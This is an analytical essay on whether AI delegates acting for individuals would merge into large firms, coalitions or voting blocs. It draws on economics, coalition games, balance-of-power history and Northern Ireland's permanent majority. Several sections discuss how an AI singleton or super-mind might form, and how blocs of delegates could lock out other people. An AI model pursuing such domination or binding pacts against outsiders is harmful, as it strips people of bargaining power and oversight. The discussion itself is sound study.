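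Hart developed the *property-rights theory* of the firm with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. In this theory, owning something means having the right to decide whatever the contracts leave open. If the plant's owner buys the mine, they can order cleaner coal and replace a manager who refuses, so it becomes safe to build next door. But the mine's former owner, now an employee, needs permission to try a new idea, and her boss can demand part of the gain in return, so she has less reason to look for improvements. Whether the two should merge depends on whose investment matters more.

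Capable delegates could write longer contracts, which would leave less for an owner to decide. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that very rational parties might not even need to describe future events. If they can foresee how much they might gain or lose, they can design a contract that works as well as a complete one. According to VoxEU, this argument is why Hart, in nearly all his recent work, ignores the theory that made him famous. Delegates may come closer than people to the rationality the argument assumes. If so, ownership would matter less for them than for power plants.

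### Dai's argument for very large units

In 2019 Dai described how AI could concentrate an economy without any merging of goals. Many industries have *economies of scale*, meaning large producers have lower costs per unit. Companies still stop growing at some point because the difficulty of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that a company whose workers were all AIs loyal to its chief executive would avoid nearly all the coordination costs caused by differences in values, so it could grow much larger. The workers could be copies of one AI, and they wouldn't need explicit utility functions.

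One of the gains that Dai lists comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose drivers can reach a garage only by a private toll road. If the toll and the garage together cost *P* pounds, 12 − *P* drivers come each day, and serving them costs the owners nothing. Two separate owners, each maximising their own profit, would charge £4 each. Four drivers would come, and each owner would make £16. A single owner would charge £6 for both, attract six drivers and make £36. The merger would therefore raise total profit by £4 a day and save each driver £2. The separate owners could get the same result by agreeing to charge £3 each, but either could then gain by raising their own price, so they would need a way to enforce the agreement.

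Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why one AI shouldn't control the whole economy. Some countries might notice this, nationalise everything under one AI and outcompete the rest.

Personal delegates can't get these savings just by running on the same model. A million copies that serve a million people still have different interests to protect, whereas the copies in Dai's company all serve one boss. But if companies or states organised like Dai's company pulled far ahead, people with separate delegates might have to combine to keep up.

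Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also think that many limits on the size of firms come from human limitations. People communicate slowly and mostly dislike work, so firms have to pay to supervise them. Developers could in principle design AI workers that share information almost instantly and have no wish to shirk. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which firms can merge or split as the cost of running a large organisation falls. At some point, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few giants that operate across many industries. If delegates behaved like the firms in this model, people would get less warning than Barnett expects.

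However, Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what today's AI agents are trying to achieve. A company staffed by copies with the same hidden flaw would still have agency costs.

*What fully automated firms will look like* gives another reason to doubt that one company would take over everything, though its author is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes such firms. Planning inside a company can be quicker than competition, but the planners need an outside measure of whether they are right, which today is profit and loss. A company that grew too large could drift from what customers want, with no competitor to show that something better was possible. The essay still predicts much larger firms, and a worse agency problem between the AIs that run them and their shareholders, who would know almost nothing by comparison.

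### When should headquarters own everything?

In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge this requires is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses property-rights theory to work out what happens if AI can collect that knowledge.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. All three put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then share the proceeds according to how much each adds, averaged over every order in which the three could join the business. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one.

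The result depends on two numbers. The *coordination multiplier* is how many times as much a manager's extra effort produces when the cafés operate together instead of separately. *Local autonomy* is the share, from 0 to 1, of a manager's extra output that she could produce without headquarters.

Suppose an extra day of a manager's effort produces £60 when she works with headquarters and they have only her café. Local autonomy is 0.2, so she could produce £12 alone. Of the six possible orders of joining, she comes straight after headquarters in one and before headquarters in three. In the other two she joins last, and it makes no difference who owns the cafés. Leaving those two aside, her reward for the extra day is:

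- if she owns her café: £60 × 1/6 + £12 × 1/2 = £16
- if headquarters owns both: £60 × multiplier × 1/6 = £10 × multiplier

She therefore has more reason to work hard under central ownership if the multiplier is above 1.6. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns both cafés, so central ownership is better overall whenever

coordination multiplier > 1 + 3 × local autonomy.

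Central ownership can also win below this threshold if the effort of headquarters matters enough.

Now suppose that a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of her customers, and that she can't pass this knowledge on. When she and headquarters work together without the other manager, the second café adds nothing, because neither of them knows its customers. Her reward under central ownership falls to £10, against £16 if she owns her café, and headquarters has the same incentives either way. Local ownership is then better however large the multiplier is, which is Hayek's argument expressed in terms of property rights.

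Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI undermines it by making local knowledge transferable. AI can digitise old records, learn experts' unspoken habits from how they work and find patterns that no person would notice. Once the knowledge can be transferred, the original threshold applies again. AI also increases how much information headquarters can process. In a version of the model with 100 cafés and local autonomy of 0.2, headquarters needs a multiplier above about 2.4 if it can process information from only 50 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can process information from all 100.

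A personal delegate's local knowledge is mostly about its principal. The better Ana's delegate has recorded her unspoken preferences, the less a central agent would lose by taking over, provided it could get the data.

But managers in the model can't work together without headquarters, while delegates would be free to. If two managers who owned their cafés could coordinate them just as well without headquarters, the threshold would become (1 + 2 × autonomy) ÷ (1 − autonomy). At an autonomy of 0.2 it rises only from 1.6 to 1.75, but at 0.5 it rises from 2.5 to 4. Delegates that can do a lot for themselves and form coalitions easily therefore need a central owner much less than they would in the original model.

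### Evidence that control is moving to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig found early examples in retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and managers at headquarters decided what each one would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers grew from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Across the private sector, the average share of an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

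These figures fit the theory but don't test it very well. Large firms may buy more technology because they can afford to, and a firm can sell more without taking decisions away from its local managers. The trends also mostly predate capable AI and, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, may not predict its effects. Other research suggests the opposite. *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites an earlier study by Brynjolfsson himself, with Lorin Hitt, which documented that information technology decentralised firms, and a model in which cheaper communication makes organisations flatter.

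Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several conditions that would keep decisions local:

- **Knowledge that AI can't capture.** AI may struggle with rare situations and with unusual personal preferences.
- **Delay.** A radio signal takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act for itself.
- **Incomplete contracts between machines.** AI agents create new situations that no contract foresaw, so local agents may still need the right to decide.
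- **Law and public preference.** Governments can restrict mergers or require companies to let customers take their data elsewhere, and people may insist on a human judge or therapist.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. The other exceptions depend on politics and on what people want, including wishes like Ana's for a delegate of her own. They also note that knowledge can move outwards from headquarters. If a local café could use everything headquarters knows, it might manage well on its own. Delegates that run on the same powerful model already have much of this advantage.

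### The case for many small units

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), concentrate on the cost of using markets. An AI agent could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them, all at very low marginal cost. Its time is also cheap, so it could hold many negotiations at once and start them early, for example by asking about summer rentals a year and a half ahead. Firms might then buy things they now make themselves.

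Cheap agents could also make better kinds of market practical. Some matching methods produce stable pairs of workers and employers, but they require everyone to rank a long list of options, which most people would find exhausting. A delegate could rank the options for them. People would get some of the benefits of central coordination while keeping separate delegates.

Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that agents could make some markets worse. If every jobseeker's agent sends hundreds of applications, employers may struggle to find the right person. They also deliberately leave out AI that far surpasses humans at everything, so their argument applies more to the next few years than to the delegates Dai has in mind.

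In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh's work, Bryan (2025) accepts that agents could in principle allow much more detailed contracts between separate firms. But a carmaker's agent would need information from employees who might hide it to protect their jobs. Someone would also have to sign a 20,000-page contract that no human could understand, and it is unclear whether the signer should be liable. Hadfield and Koh add that people fill gaps in their contracts with informal norms because they value the future relationship. AI agents would need to learn to do the same. Until law and custom adapt, firms may miss out on many of the savings from cheap contracting.

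Krier offers another reason to expect many agents. In a post that *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* quotes, he argues that no single genius model will do everything, because computation is costly and a model can consider only so much information at once. He thinks that most innovation comes from cooperation and competition, and that most of the value of AI will come from products adapted to particular users.

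The reply to Krier is that the same few general models are already the best at almost every task. People trade and sign contracts partly because they can't copy skills from one head to another. AIs might directly share what they learn, which would leave them little reason to stay separate. Some readers objected that even a general model needs different information for each job, and that copies that keep learning may become too different to share skills easily.

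This dispute is about how many kinds of worker there will be, which doesn't settle how many people they will serve. Dai's giant company could employ thousands of specialised agents that all obey one person. Identical copies of one general model could also serve Ana and Ben separately and bargain hard with each other. Krier could therefore be right about specialisation and still be wrong that power would stay divided. His critics could be right about general models, but that wouldn't show that delegates would merge.

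### People are neither assets nor employees

A company that takes over another buys buildings, machines, patents and contracts. Delegates could similarly hand a merged agent control of driveways, savings and the authority to sign, but the merged agent couldn't acquire Ana herself. Even an employee gives up only limited control, and Coase noted that a contract with no limits would be "voluntary slavery", which a court would refuse to enforce. The founding terms of a merged agent could come close to such a contract if they covered every decision that Ana's delegate used to make for her.

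An owner who sells a company can also take the money and leave, and loses nothing more if the buyer runs it badly. Ana can't leave her own life, so a generous payment at the start wouldn't protect her from later decisions about her home or her health.

Firms can also dismiss people. In Hart's example, buying the mine helps only because the plant can replace the manager. If nobody else could run the mine, she could demand a huge pay rise and would have as much power as before. A merged agent can't replace Ana with someone else and still be serving Ana, but being irreplaceable gives her power only if the other members need something from her. If AI does most of the work and she has already handed over her driveway and savings, they may need very little.

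Ana would therefore keep more bargaining power if she merged control of only some things. She could let a shared agent manage the driveway, where coordination saves money and mistakes do little harm, while her own delegate kept control of her savings and of any decision that needs her consent.

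## Alliances of delegates: joining the strongest bloc or balancing against it

Most of the examples so far involve two parties, who either reach an agreement or don't. With three or more, some of them can combine against the rest. A bloc that controls enough money, equipment or force can do this without winning a vote.

### When full union pays but doesn't last

Suppose Ana, Ben and their neighbour Cara each have solar panels and a battery, and their delegates sell the power. Alone, each earns £10 a month. Any two who pool their batteries earn £60 between them, and all three together earn £120. Game theorists call this a *coalition game*, which is defined by what each possible group could earn by itself.

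This game is *superadditive*, meaning that separate groups can always earn at least as much together as apart. The *grand coalition*, which includes everyone, therefore earns the most. It can last only if it divides its £120 so that no group could do better by leaving. The divisions that meet this condition make up the *core*. An equal split of £40 each is in the core, because any pair then has £80 and could earn only £60 by itself.

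If all three together earned only £80 instead of £120, perhaps because the cable to the grid can't carry any more, they would still earn more than the £70 that a pair and one person alone would earn in total. But the core would be empty. Each pair must get at least £60 or it will leave, and each person belongs to two pairs, so the three shares would have to add up to at least £90. If Ana and Ben get £30 each and Cara gets £20, then Ben and Cara have £50 between them and could leave to share £60. Ana could then win one of them back with a better offer, and the bargaining could go on forever.

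In Dai's argument, agents merge until no further merger would produce a gain. In this example, the last merger produces a gain but may still break up unless its terms stop members from leaving.

### Blocs that profit from outsiders' losses

So far, Ana and Ben's £60 hasn't depended on what Cara does, and their pact hasn't hurt her. Suppose instead that the three compete for space on the cable. If they act separately, each earns £20. If two coordinate, they can fill the cable whenever prices are high, so they earn £60 between them and the third earns nothing. If all three coordinate, they earn £66 in total.

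The pair's members gain £20 between them and Cara loses £20, so the pair creates no value. Delegates can therefore have a reason to form a bloc even when it doesn't make anything more efficient.

The economists Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra modelled games like this in 1999. In their model, players take turns proposing coalitions, and nobody can reopen an agreement once a coalition has formed. If the players are equally placed and very patient, they divide each coalition's earnings about equally. Ana's delegate would then propose a pair, because its share would be £30 in a pair and £22 in a full union. Cara would be left out permanently, although the three could have earned £6 more together.

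Without binding agreements, Cara could break up the pair by offering Ben £35 to join her. If Ana and Ben are bound to each other but can admit a new member by mutual consent, Cara might be able to join them, but they won't accept less than £60 between them, so she can get at most £6. Joining would then leave her better off than staying out, but still worse off than before anyone combined, when she had £20. So everyone can consent to the final merger even if the whole process has made some of them much poorer.

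### Language models choosing teammates

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied how language models sort themselves into groups. They used a *hedonic game*, in which each agent cares only about who else is in its group. Six agents, two each from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families, formed teams to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. A team's score was based on its best member in each skill, with a penalty for coordination that grew faster than the team did. Members shared the score equally. Agents could move one at a time, for up to 30 rounds.

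The researchers counted a result as stable if no agent preferred to switch teams on its own. Results were stable in 41.8% of runs when the researchers simply asked the models for their preferences, 58.4% when the models reasoned step by step, and 73.2% when the instructions also told them to compare skills, costs and their own share. Much of the improvement seems to have come from consistency, since the models with fuller instructions more often gave the same answer when a question was repeated.

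However, these figures don't show that the models found the teams that would give them the highest scores. By the paper's formula, the stronger GPT-4 agent would score about 0.57 alone and at most about 0.19 as its share of a pair's score, and every other agent would also score highest alone. The researchers tested stability by asking the models whether they would move, so the 73.2% measures how often the models settled on a team.

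The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably be more consistent. The game's rules are a bigger limitation for the question of delegates, because they exclude most of what makes blocs dangerous. A team can't harm outsiders, members can't bargain over their shares, and no agent has a principal whose property is at stake.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

Political scientists have much more evidence on what outsiders do when a powerful bloc appears, though that evidence is about states. A state is *balancing* when it joins the weaker side to stop the stronger one, and *bandwagoning* when it joins the stronger side.

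Kenneth Waltz argued that states normally balance against a state that gains too much power. They have no government above them to protect them, so they resist by arming themselves or forming alliances. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* quotes Waltz's claim that "a balance, once disrupted, will be restored in one way or another".

Stephen Walt refined the theory by arguing that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. A state is more threatening if it is nearby, has strong offensive forces or seems to have aggressive intentions. In *The origins of alliances*, he studied the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 in detail and found that states more often united against a threat than joined it. But he also identified conditions that make a state more likely to bandwagon, such as being very weak, having no available allies or facing a war that has already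 begun.

Walt (1985) argues in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that balancing against the dominant power is safer than joining it, because the dominant power's allies have to trust "in its continued benevolence". States that balance instead join partners that can't easily dominate them.

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that this view treats bandwagoning only as surrender. States balance to protect what they have, but they often bandwagon to get something they want, and may do so even when nobody threatens them. Delegates could easily behave this way, since their job is to look for good deals. Outsiders would have little reason to balance against a bloc that threatened nobody and rewarded its members well, and they would have good reason to join it.

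### The record outside modern Europe

Waltz's theory drew mostly on modern Europe, where no state managed to conquer all the others. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested it on eight cases from elsewhere. A companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), covers the rise of Assyria, the Greek cities' dealings with Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

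One power repeatedly came to dominate. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that balancing is not a universal law. They found domination likely when the leading power could govern its conquests well enough to draw strength from them and no new powers entered from outside. Europe was different partly because Russia and the United States entered at its edges.

Eight cases are enough to refute a universal law, but we can't use them to estimate how likely domination is in a new setting. The researchers also counted a power as dominant if it controlled the foreign policy of most of the others, which is much less than a merger.

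The reasons balancing failed may be more useful than the number of times it did. Kaufman and colleagues point out that every threatened state benefits from an alliance whether or not it contributes, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to others. States may also disagree about which rival is the real danger, and an alliance against one can help another dominate.

An ambitious state can exploit these problems. Hui compares Europe from 1495 to 1815 with China from 656 to 221 BCE, where a similar contest between independent states ended with one of them, Qin, ruling them all. Hui argues that a state seeking domination can split its opponents with bribes and deception, and can reform its own administration so that each conquest provides the resources for the next.

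Delegates might meet both conditions for domination. Dai's company of loyal AI workers would be very good at running whatever it acquired. New powers could still appear if an outside developer trained a better model, but a bloc that controlled most of the world's chips could prevent this.

### The race to sign

Suppose a bloc has 40 units of resources, and six independent delegates have 10 each. If the six combine, they outweigh the bloc 60 to 40. But if the bloc recruits two of them, it has 60 and the other four have 40.

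The bloc could offer 15 units each to the first two delegates that join and let later ones keep 5. If all six join, the two early joiners have 30 units between them, the four late ones have 20, and the bloc's original members have 50. The original members gain despite the generous early offers, while the six together have 50 units instead of the 60 they would have kept by all holding out. Yet any delegate that expected two others to sign would serve its principal best by signing before them.

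The six could protect themselves by making a binding agreement first. If it required each of them to give up 6 units for joining the bloc, an early joiner would end up with 9 instead of 10, so none would join. A binding agreement would also stop members from leaving the work to others, a problem that has weakened alliances between states.

Being able to bind themselves quickly therefore helps both the delegates forming a bloc and those balancing against it, and much depends on who is ready first. The Chinese states had more than four centuries to notice the danger and respond, but delegates might sign up the decisive two members in seconds. Delegates that had to wait for their principals' approval would be at a disadvantage. A defensive pact signed in advance would help.

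Reliable commitments also weaken Walt's reason for balancing, which is that joining the strongest side means trusting its benevolence. If a bloc can prove that its goal gives Ana a fixed share, she doesn't need that trust, and joining is safer for her than it has been for states. Delegates that can't verify such promises have the same reason as states to stay out.

All this assumes that the bloc can take resources from delegates that refuse. If courts and police prevent that, a lone delegate keeps its 10 units and can turn down a bad offer. The bloc might still harm it legally, for example by crowding it off the cable.

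### Would many AIs stay in balance?

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that a world with many AIs would probably not collapse into a singleton, at least in the medium term. In the usual story, one AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up, which requires it to double its abilities in much less time than its lead over its rivals. Millidge doubts that an AI could do this, because training a successor takes three to six months, new hardware takes longer, and each extra unit of effort seems to bring smaller improvements.

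A leader could also win slowly, by using its larger resources to grow faster. Millidge answers with an analogy to strategy games such as Civilization, where a player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps growing until nobody can stop them, but one who gets ahead of other people soon faces an alliance. In a December 2025 talk, Millidge said there is a big gap between "more powerful than anybody" and "more powerful than everybody".

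The size of that gap depends on growth rates. Suppose a leader has 30 units and seven rivals have 10 each. If the leader grows by 20% a year and the rivals by 10%, the leader needs almost ten years to outweigh all seven combined. If the leader doubles every year and the rivals still grow by 10%, it needs about 17 months. Millidge accepts that extremely fast growth would leave too little time for coalitions to work. But AIs, unlike historical states, could communicate as easily as players in a game.

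The best reply is that the coalition may itself lead to a singleton. In Millidge's games, the shifting alliances usually settle into two huge ones of almost equal strength, which fight until the end because only one side can win. Delegates would mostly want things for their principals rather than victory, so the two alliances could both gain by ending the fight. Millidge mentions the obvious deal of sharing the universe in proportion to power. Only the difficulty of enforcing that deal would then keep the two sides apart.

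Millidge largely concedes this in the talk, saying that AIs that can read each other's thoughts might combine into a "super-mind", and that at some point joining might be better than staying out. Coalitions defend well against a leader that tries to conquer everyone, but much less well against one that rewards others for joining.

Millidge still sees ways that such a merger might not last. Parts of the super-mind might start working for themselves, as cancer cells do in a body. Or minds might merge only temporarily, like slime mould cells, which gather to reproduce and then separate. But even if Millidge is right that balance would persist, it might be between two enormous alliances. Ana's delegate could perhaps choose between them, but neither would need her much, and she would have little power of her own.

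## Voting blocs and permanent majorities

Krier would let delegates bargain with money over matters such as delivery routes, but would settle others, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by giving each person an equal vote. This stops rich people from buying every decision, but delegates can still agree to vote together, and a group with just over half the votes can win every time.

### Why ordinary majorities shift

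Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara divide £90 each month by majority vote. They could take £30 each, but Ana and Ben can vote for £45 each and leave Cara with nothing. Cara can then offer Ben £50 and keep £40. Ana now has nothing, so she can offer Cara £45, and so on. In any division, at least one person has some of the money, and the other two can vote to split that person's share between them. The core is therefore empty, because a majority can always replace one division with another that its members prefer.

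This instability helps losers like Cara, who can always try to win back one of the others. Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, observed that the preference patterns that supposedly keep democracies stable are essentially the ones that make majority choices unstable. Mackie re-examined the best-known historical examples of such cycles and thinks almost all of them are mistaken. But Cara may benefit even if the majority never changes, since Ana and Ben might give her something not to tempt either of them away.

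### A pact that nobody can break

If Ana's and Ben's delegates bind themselves to vote together permanently and split the money equally, Ben can't accept Cara's offer of £50. Ana and Ben each get £45 every month, and Cara gets nothing. If the three had taken turns at losing, each would have averaged £30 a month.

Any two of them could have made this pact, and the first pair to agree shuts out the third person. If each pair is equally likely to be first, each person has a two-thirds chance of £45 a month and a one-third chance of nothing, which still averages £30. Most people would prefer the shifting majorities, because they would rather lose some months than risk losing all of them. But once such pacts are possible, a delegate that waits may leave its principal shut out, as Cara was.

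Human politicians can rarely make pacts this firm, since they can change their minds and courts usually won't enforce a promise about a vote. Two delegates could make such a pact by building a joint successor that casts both their votes.

### How large a winning bloc should be

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that winners should share their gains with as few people as possible. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* quotes his claim that "only minimum winning coalitions occur" under certain conditions. One side's gains must equal the other's losses, the players must be able to pay each other, and they must be rational and perfectly informed. In real situations that resemble this, people build coalitions only as large as they think they need to win. A hundred delegates deciding by majority vote would form a bloc of 51 and leave out the other 49.

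If larger groups produce larger gains, as in the solar panel example, a bloc may do better by admitting more members. Blocs also recruit spare members when they aren't sure who will turn up or stay loyal. Delegates that could verify each other's commitments would need fewer spares than human parties do, so their majorities might be narrower.

Another objection led to a dispute that Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, recounts. In 1971 Robert Butterworth described a game with five players, in which the winners' gains come from the losers:

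| Size of winning side | Each winner | Each loser |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +10 | −15 |
| 4 | +5 | −20 |
| 5 | 0 | none |

In a coalition of four, three members could each go from +5 to +10 by expelling the fourth, who would drop from +5 to −15. The fourth could pay each of the others 6 to stay. They would then have 11 each and the fourth would have −13, so all four would be better off than after an expulsion. Riker replied that three players would then be collecting 33, when the rules allow three players to win only 30.

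Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith found that Riker's principle holds in many games if every group within a coalition must get at least what it could win by itself. The bribe doesn't meet this condition, because the fourth player and any two of the others have only 11 + 11 − 13 = 9 between them, and they could leave and win 30. But delegates that had bound themselves permanently couldn't leave. Their bloc might therefore keep members who lose by belonging to it, because they would lose even more outside.

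### Measuring a bloc's power

A voter's share of the votes can be a poor guide to their influence. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed measuring power by imagining that voters join a proposal's supporters one at a time, in random order. The voter who turns a losing group into a winning one is *pivotal*, and a voter's power is the share of all possible orders in which they are pivotal. John Banzhaf's measure counts the combinations of yes and no votes in which a voter could change the result by switching, then compares this count with everyone else's.

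If 100 people have one vote each and 51 votes win, both measures give each person 1% of the power. The table shows what happens if some of them always vote together and the rest vote separately.

| Votes in the bloc | Shapley–Shubik power | Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 62% |
| 40 | 66% | Over 99.99% |
| 51 | 100% | 100% |

With 40 votes, the bloc is pivotal whenever between 11 and 50 of the other 60 voters join before it does. That covers 40 of its 61 possible positions in the order, or 66%. Banzhaf's figure is higher because it is calculated as if the other 60 voters tossed coins, in which case they would almost never agree strongly enough to outvote the bloc. Real outsiders might organise against it, which would reduce its power on either measure.

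If a bloc holds 51 of 100 votes and always votes together, the other 49 voters have 49% of the votes but no power, because they can't change the result of a majority vote even when they all agree.

### Blocs inside blocs

The 51 members must also decide how to cast their votes. If they do so by majority, 26 of them control the bloc and therefore all 100 votes. If those 26 have a pact of their own and also decide by majority, 14 of them control all 100 votes. Repeating this step reduces the controlling group to 8, then 5, then 3, and finally 2.

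It isn't obvious why anyone would accept this. The 25 members the inner group outvotes could join the 49 outsiders and win by 74 votes to 26. Before joining, they could also insist on inspecting the other delegates for secret pacts.

Bloc members outside the inner group might stay because they can't leave, or because the inner group gives them slightly more than they expect to get elsewhere. Fear of exclusion may also keep them loyal. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) argues that when leaders can choose their backers from a large pool, current backers are more loyal because they worry more about being left out of future coalitions. The paper is about governments, but an inner group with many potential recruits could exploit the same fear.

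The outvoted members may also care more about a disagreement with the outsiders than about their quarrel with the inner group. This helped one party govern Northern Ireland for half a century.

### Northern Ireland's lasting majority

The Ulster Unionist Party won every election to Northern Ireland's parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended that parliament in 1972. Unionists, who were mostly Protestant, wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, while nationalists, who were mostly Catholic, wanted a united Ireland. Most voters backed unionists, who won 67% of the vote in 1921 under proportional representation, a system that gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes.

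Pringle (1980), in *Electoral Systems and Political Manipulation*, argues that Northern Ireland's Unionist Party worried more about a split among Protestants than about nationalists. By 1925 unemployment had reached 24%, and many working-class Protestants in Belfast voted for Labour or independent unionists. The party fell from 40 of the 52 seats to 32. Before the next election, it replaced proportional representation with single-member constituencies for all but the four university seats.

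| | 1925 votes | 1925 seats | 1929 votes | 1929 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unionist Party | 55.0% | 32 | 50.7% | 37 |
| Independent unionists | 9.0% | 4 | 14.2% | 3 |
| Labour | 4.7% | 3 | 8.9% | 1 |
| Nationalists and Republicans | 29.2% | 12 | 13.0% | 11 |

The vote shares exclude the 22 of 52 seats where nobody stood against the winner, which partly explains the large fall in the nationalist vote. But Labour and the independent unionists clearly gained votes and lost seats. The prime minister, Lord Craigavon, said he wanted members who were either for the union or against it. Each constituency now had only one official Unionist candidate, and the party implied that a vote for anyone else was a vote against the union.

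A narrower group also came to control the party. Its leaders no longer needed working-class candidates to win working-class votes. Pringle found that the new Unionist candidates of 1929 included more landowners than those who had stood only in 1921, and no skilled workers, though the numbers are small.

Whyte (1983), in *How much discrimination was there under the unionist regime, 1921-68?*, agrees that the 1929 change did more harm to Labour and independent unionists than to nationalists. The evidence of unfairness to nationalists is much stronger for local councils. After the government abolished proportional representation in council elections and redrew the boundaries, Unionists took over 13 councils that nationalists had won in 1920. Nationalists ended up with 11 of the 73 councils, and Unionists ran the city of Derry although most of its adults were Catholic.

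Unionist rule ended through British intervention rather than an election. In the 1960s a civil rights movement campaigned against discrimination in jobs and housing, and against what UK Parliament's *Direct rule* calls the party's "persistent majority". Violence grew, and Britain sent troops. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Assuming full and direct responsibility*, British officials were already planning in early 1969 for a minister from London to take over. Britain imposed direct rule in March 1972, weeks after soldiers shot dead 13 people at a civil rights march in Derry. The excluded minority could appeal to a more powerful government, although it took 50 years to step in. A minority excluded by a permanent majority in a singleton would have nobody to appeal to.

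### Rules that could restrain a bloc

One remedy is a *supermajority* rule, which requires more than a simple majority for any change. If 67 of 100 votes are needed, a bloc of 51 can no longer pass changes alone. Its Shapley–Shubik power falls from 100% to 68%, and the 49 outsiders get the other 32%. But the bloc could recruit 16 more members. If it then decided by majority, 34 members could control it, and 18 of those 34 could control the group of 34. The supermajority rule would then have raised the size of this innermost controlling group only from 14 to 18, unless the bloc also had to use supermajorities internally.

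Supermajority rules favour the status quo even when there are no voting blocs. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, sets out Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never counts a vote against the option it supports, and lets a single changed vote break any tie. Under a supermajority rule, someone harmed by the status quo needs more allies to change it. Simple majorities may therefore protect minorities better as long as voters can change sides, but a permanent pact removes that protection.

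A *minority veto* lets a particular group block decisions that affect it. *Power-sharing* gives groups a proportional share of offices or money, so that a majority can't take everything. If Ana, Ben and Cara each controlled £30 of the £90, two of them would gain nothing by making a pact. Power-sharing is harder when a decision can't be divided, such as whether to close a street to lorries. Proportional representation isn't enough to protect a minority, because a party with 55% of the seats can still win every vote.

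Northern Ireland has used both remedies since its 1998 peace agreement. Parties receive most ministries in proportion to their seats, and some decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists. The two largest groupings must also share the leadership, so either can bring down the government by walking out. Such walkouts left Northern Ireland without a functioning government from 2017 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024.

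Governments could instead weaken the pacts directly by refusing to enforce promises about votes and requiring principals to approve each vote afresh. Ben could then accept Cara's £50. Such rules would also prevent a cheap way of buying votes that the economist Ernesto Dal Bó described in 2007. Suppose a proposal would cost each of 100 voters £10. Its sponsor promises £11 to anyone whose yes vote is decisive, and 1p to anyone else who votes yes. Each voter does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. If all 100 vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the sponsor pays £1 in total for a decision that costs the voters £1,000.

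A secret ballot would also stop this, because the sponsor couldn't check who had voted yes. It would weaken Ana and Ben's pact for the same reason. But a secret ballot protects delegates only if nobody can predict their votes by reading their code. If Ana's delegate can inspect Ben's, it may not need to see the ballot. Ben could avoid this by voting in person or by giving his delegate a secret instruction at the last moment. But he would want to check that the delegate had obeyed, and any receipt that proved this to him could also prove it to Ana.

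### Does cheap bargaining make unanimity practical?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared two drawbacks of making decisions together. One is the harm people suffer when others outvote them, which shrinks as the voting rule requires more people to agree and disappears under unanimity. The other is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which grows as more people have to consent. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

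Suppose a decision needs a share *q* of the votes, being outvoted costs each member an average of £100 × (1 − *q*)² a year, and bargaining costs £50 × *q*². The total cost is smallest when *q* is two-thirds. If delegates cut the cost of bargaining tenfold, to £5 × *q*², the best threshold would rise to about 95%. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning therefore suggests that a society with capable delegates should require much broader agreement than today's democracies do, which would prevent a bloc of 51 from dominating it.

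Some bargaining costs come from *hold-outs*, people who refuse a good deal in order to get a larger share of the gains. Suppose a new building would earn a developer £1 million and cost each of 100 neighbours £5,000. Compensating them all for this would leave £500,000 to share. But if ten neighbours demand £60,000 each, the total compensation rises to £1.05 million and the deal collapses. Delegates could make and reject offers more quickly, but they would have the same reason to hold out and might even be better at it.

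Krier proposes a regular tax on whatever price people name, so that exaggerating becomes expensive. He would also make any group that blocks a project compensate the people who would have gained from it. These measures could work, though the tax would also hit people with little money who sincerely loved their view. Hold-outs would never agree to the measures once a dispute had begun, so somebody would have to set the rules beforehand. Buchanan and Tullock thought people might agree unanimously at that stage to settle later disputes by less than a unanimous vote, because nobody yet knows which disputes they will lose.

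The political scientist Douglas Rae raised a different objection to unanimity, arguing that doing nothing is also a decision. If a factory already pollutes a street and only a unanimous vote can stop it, its owner can impose the fumes on all the neighbours by voting no.

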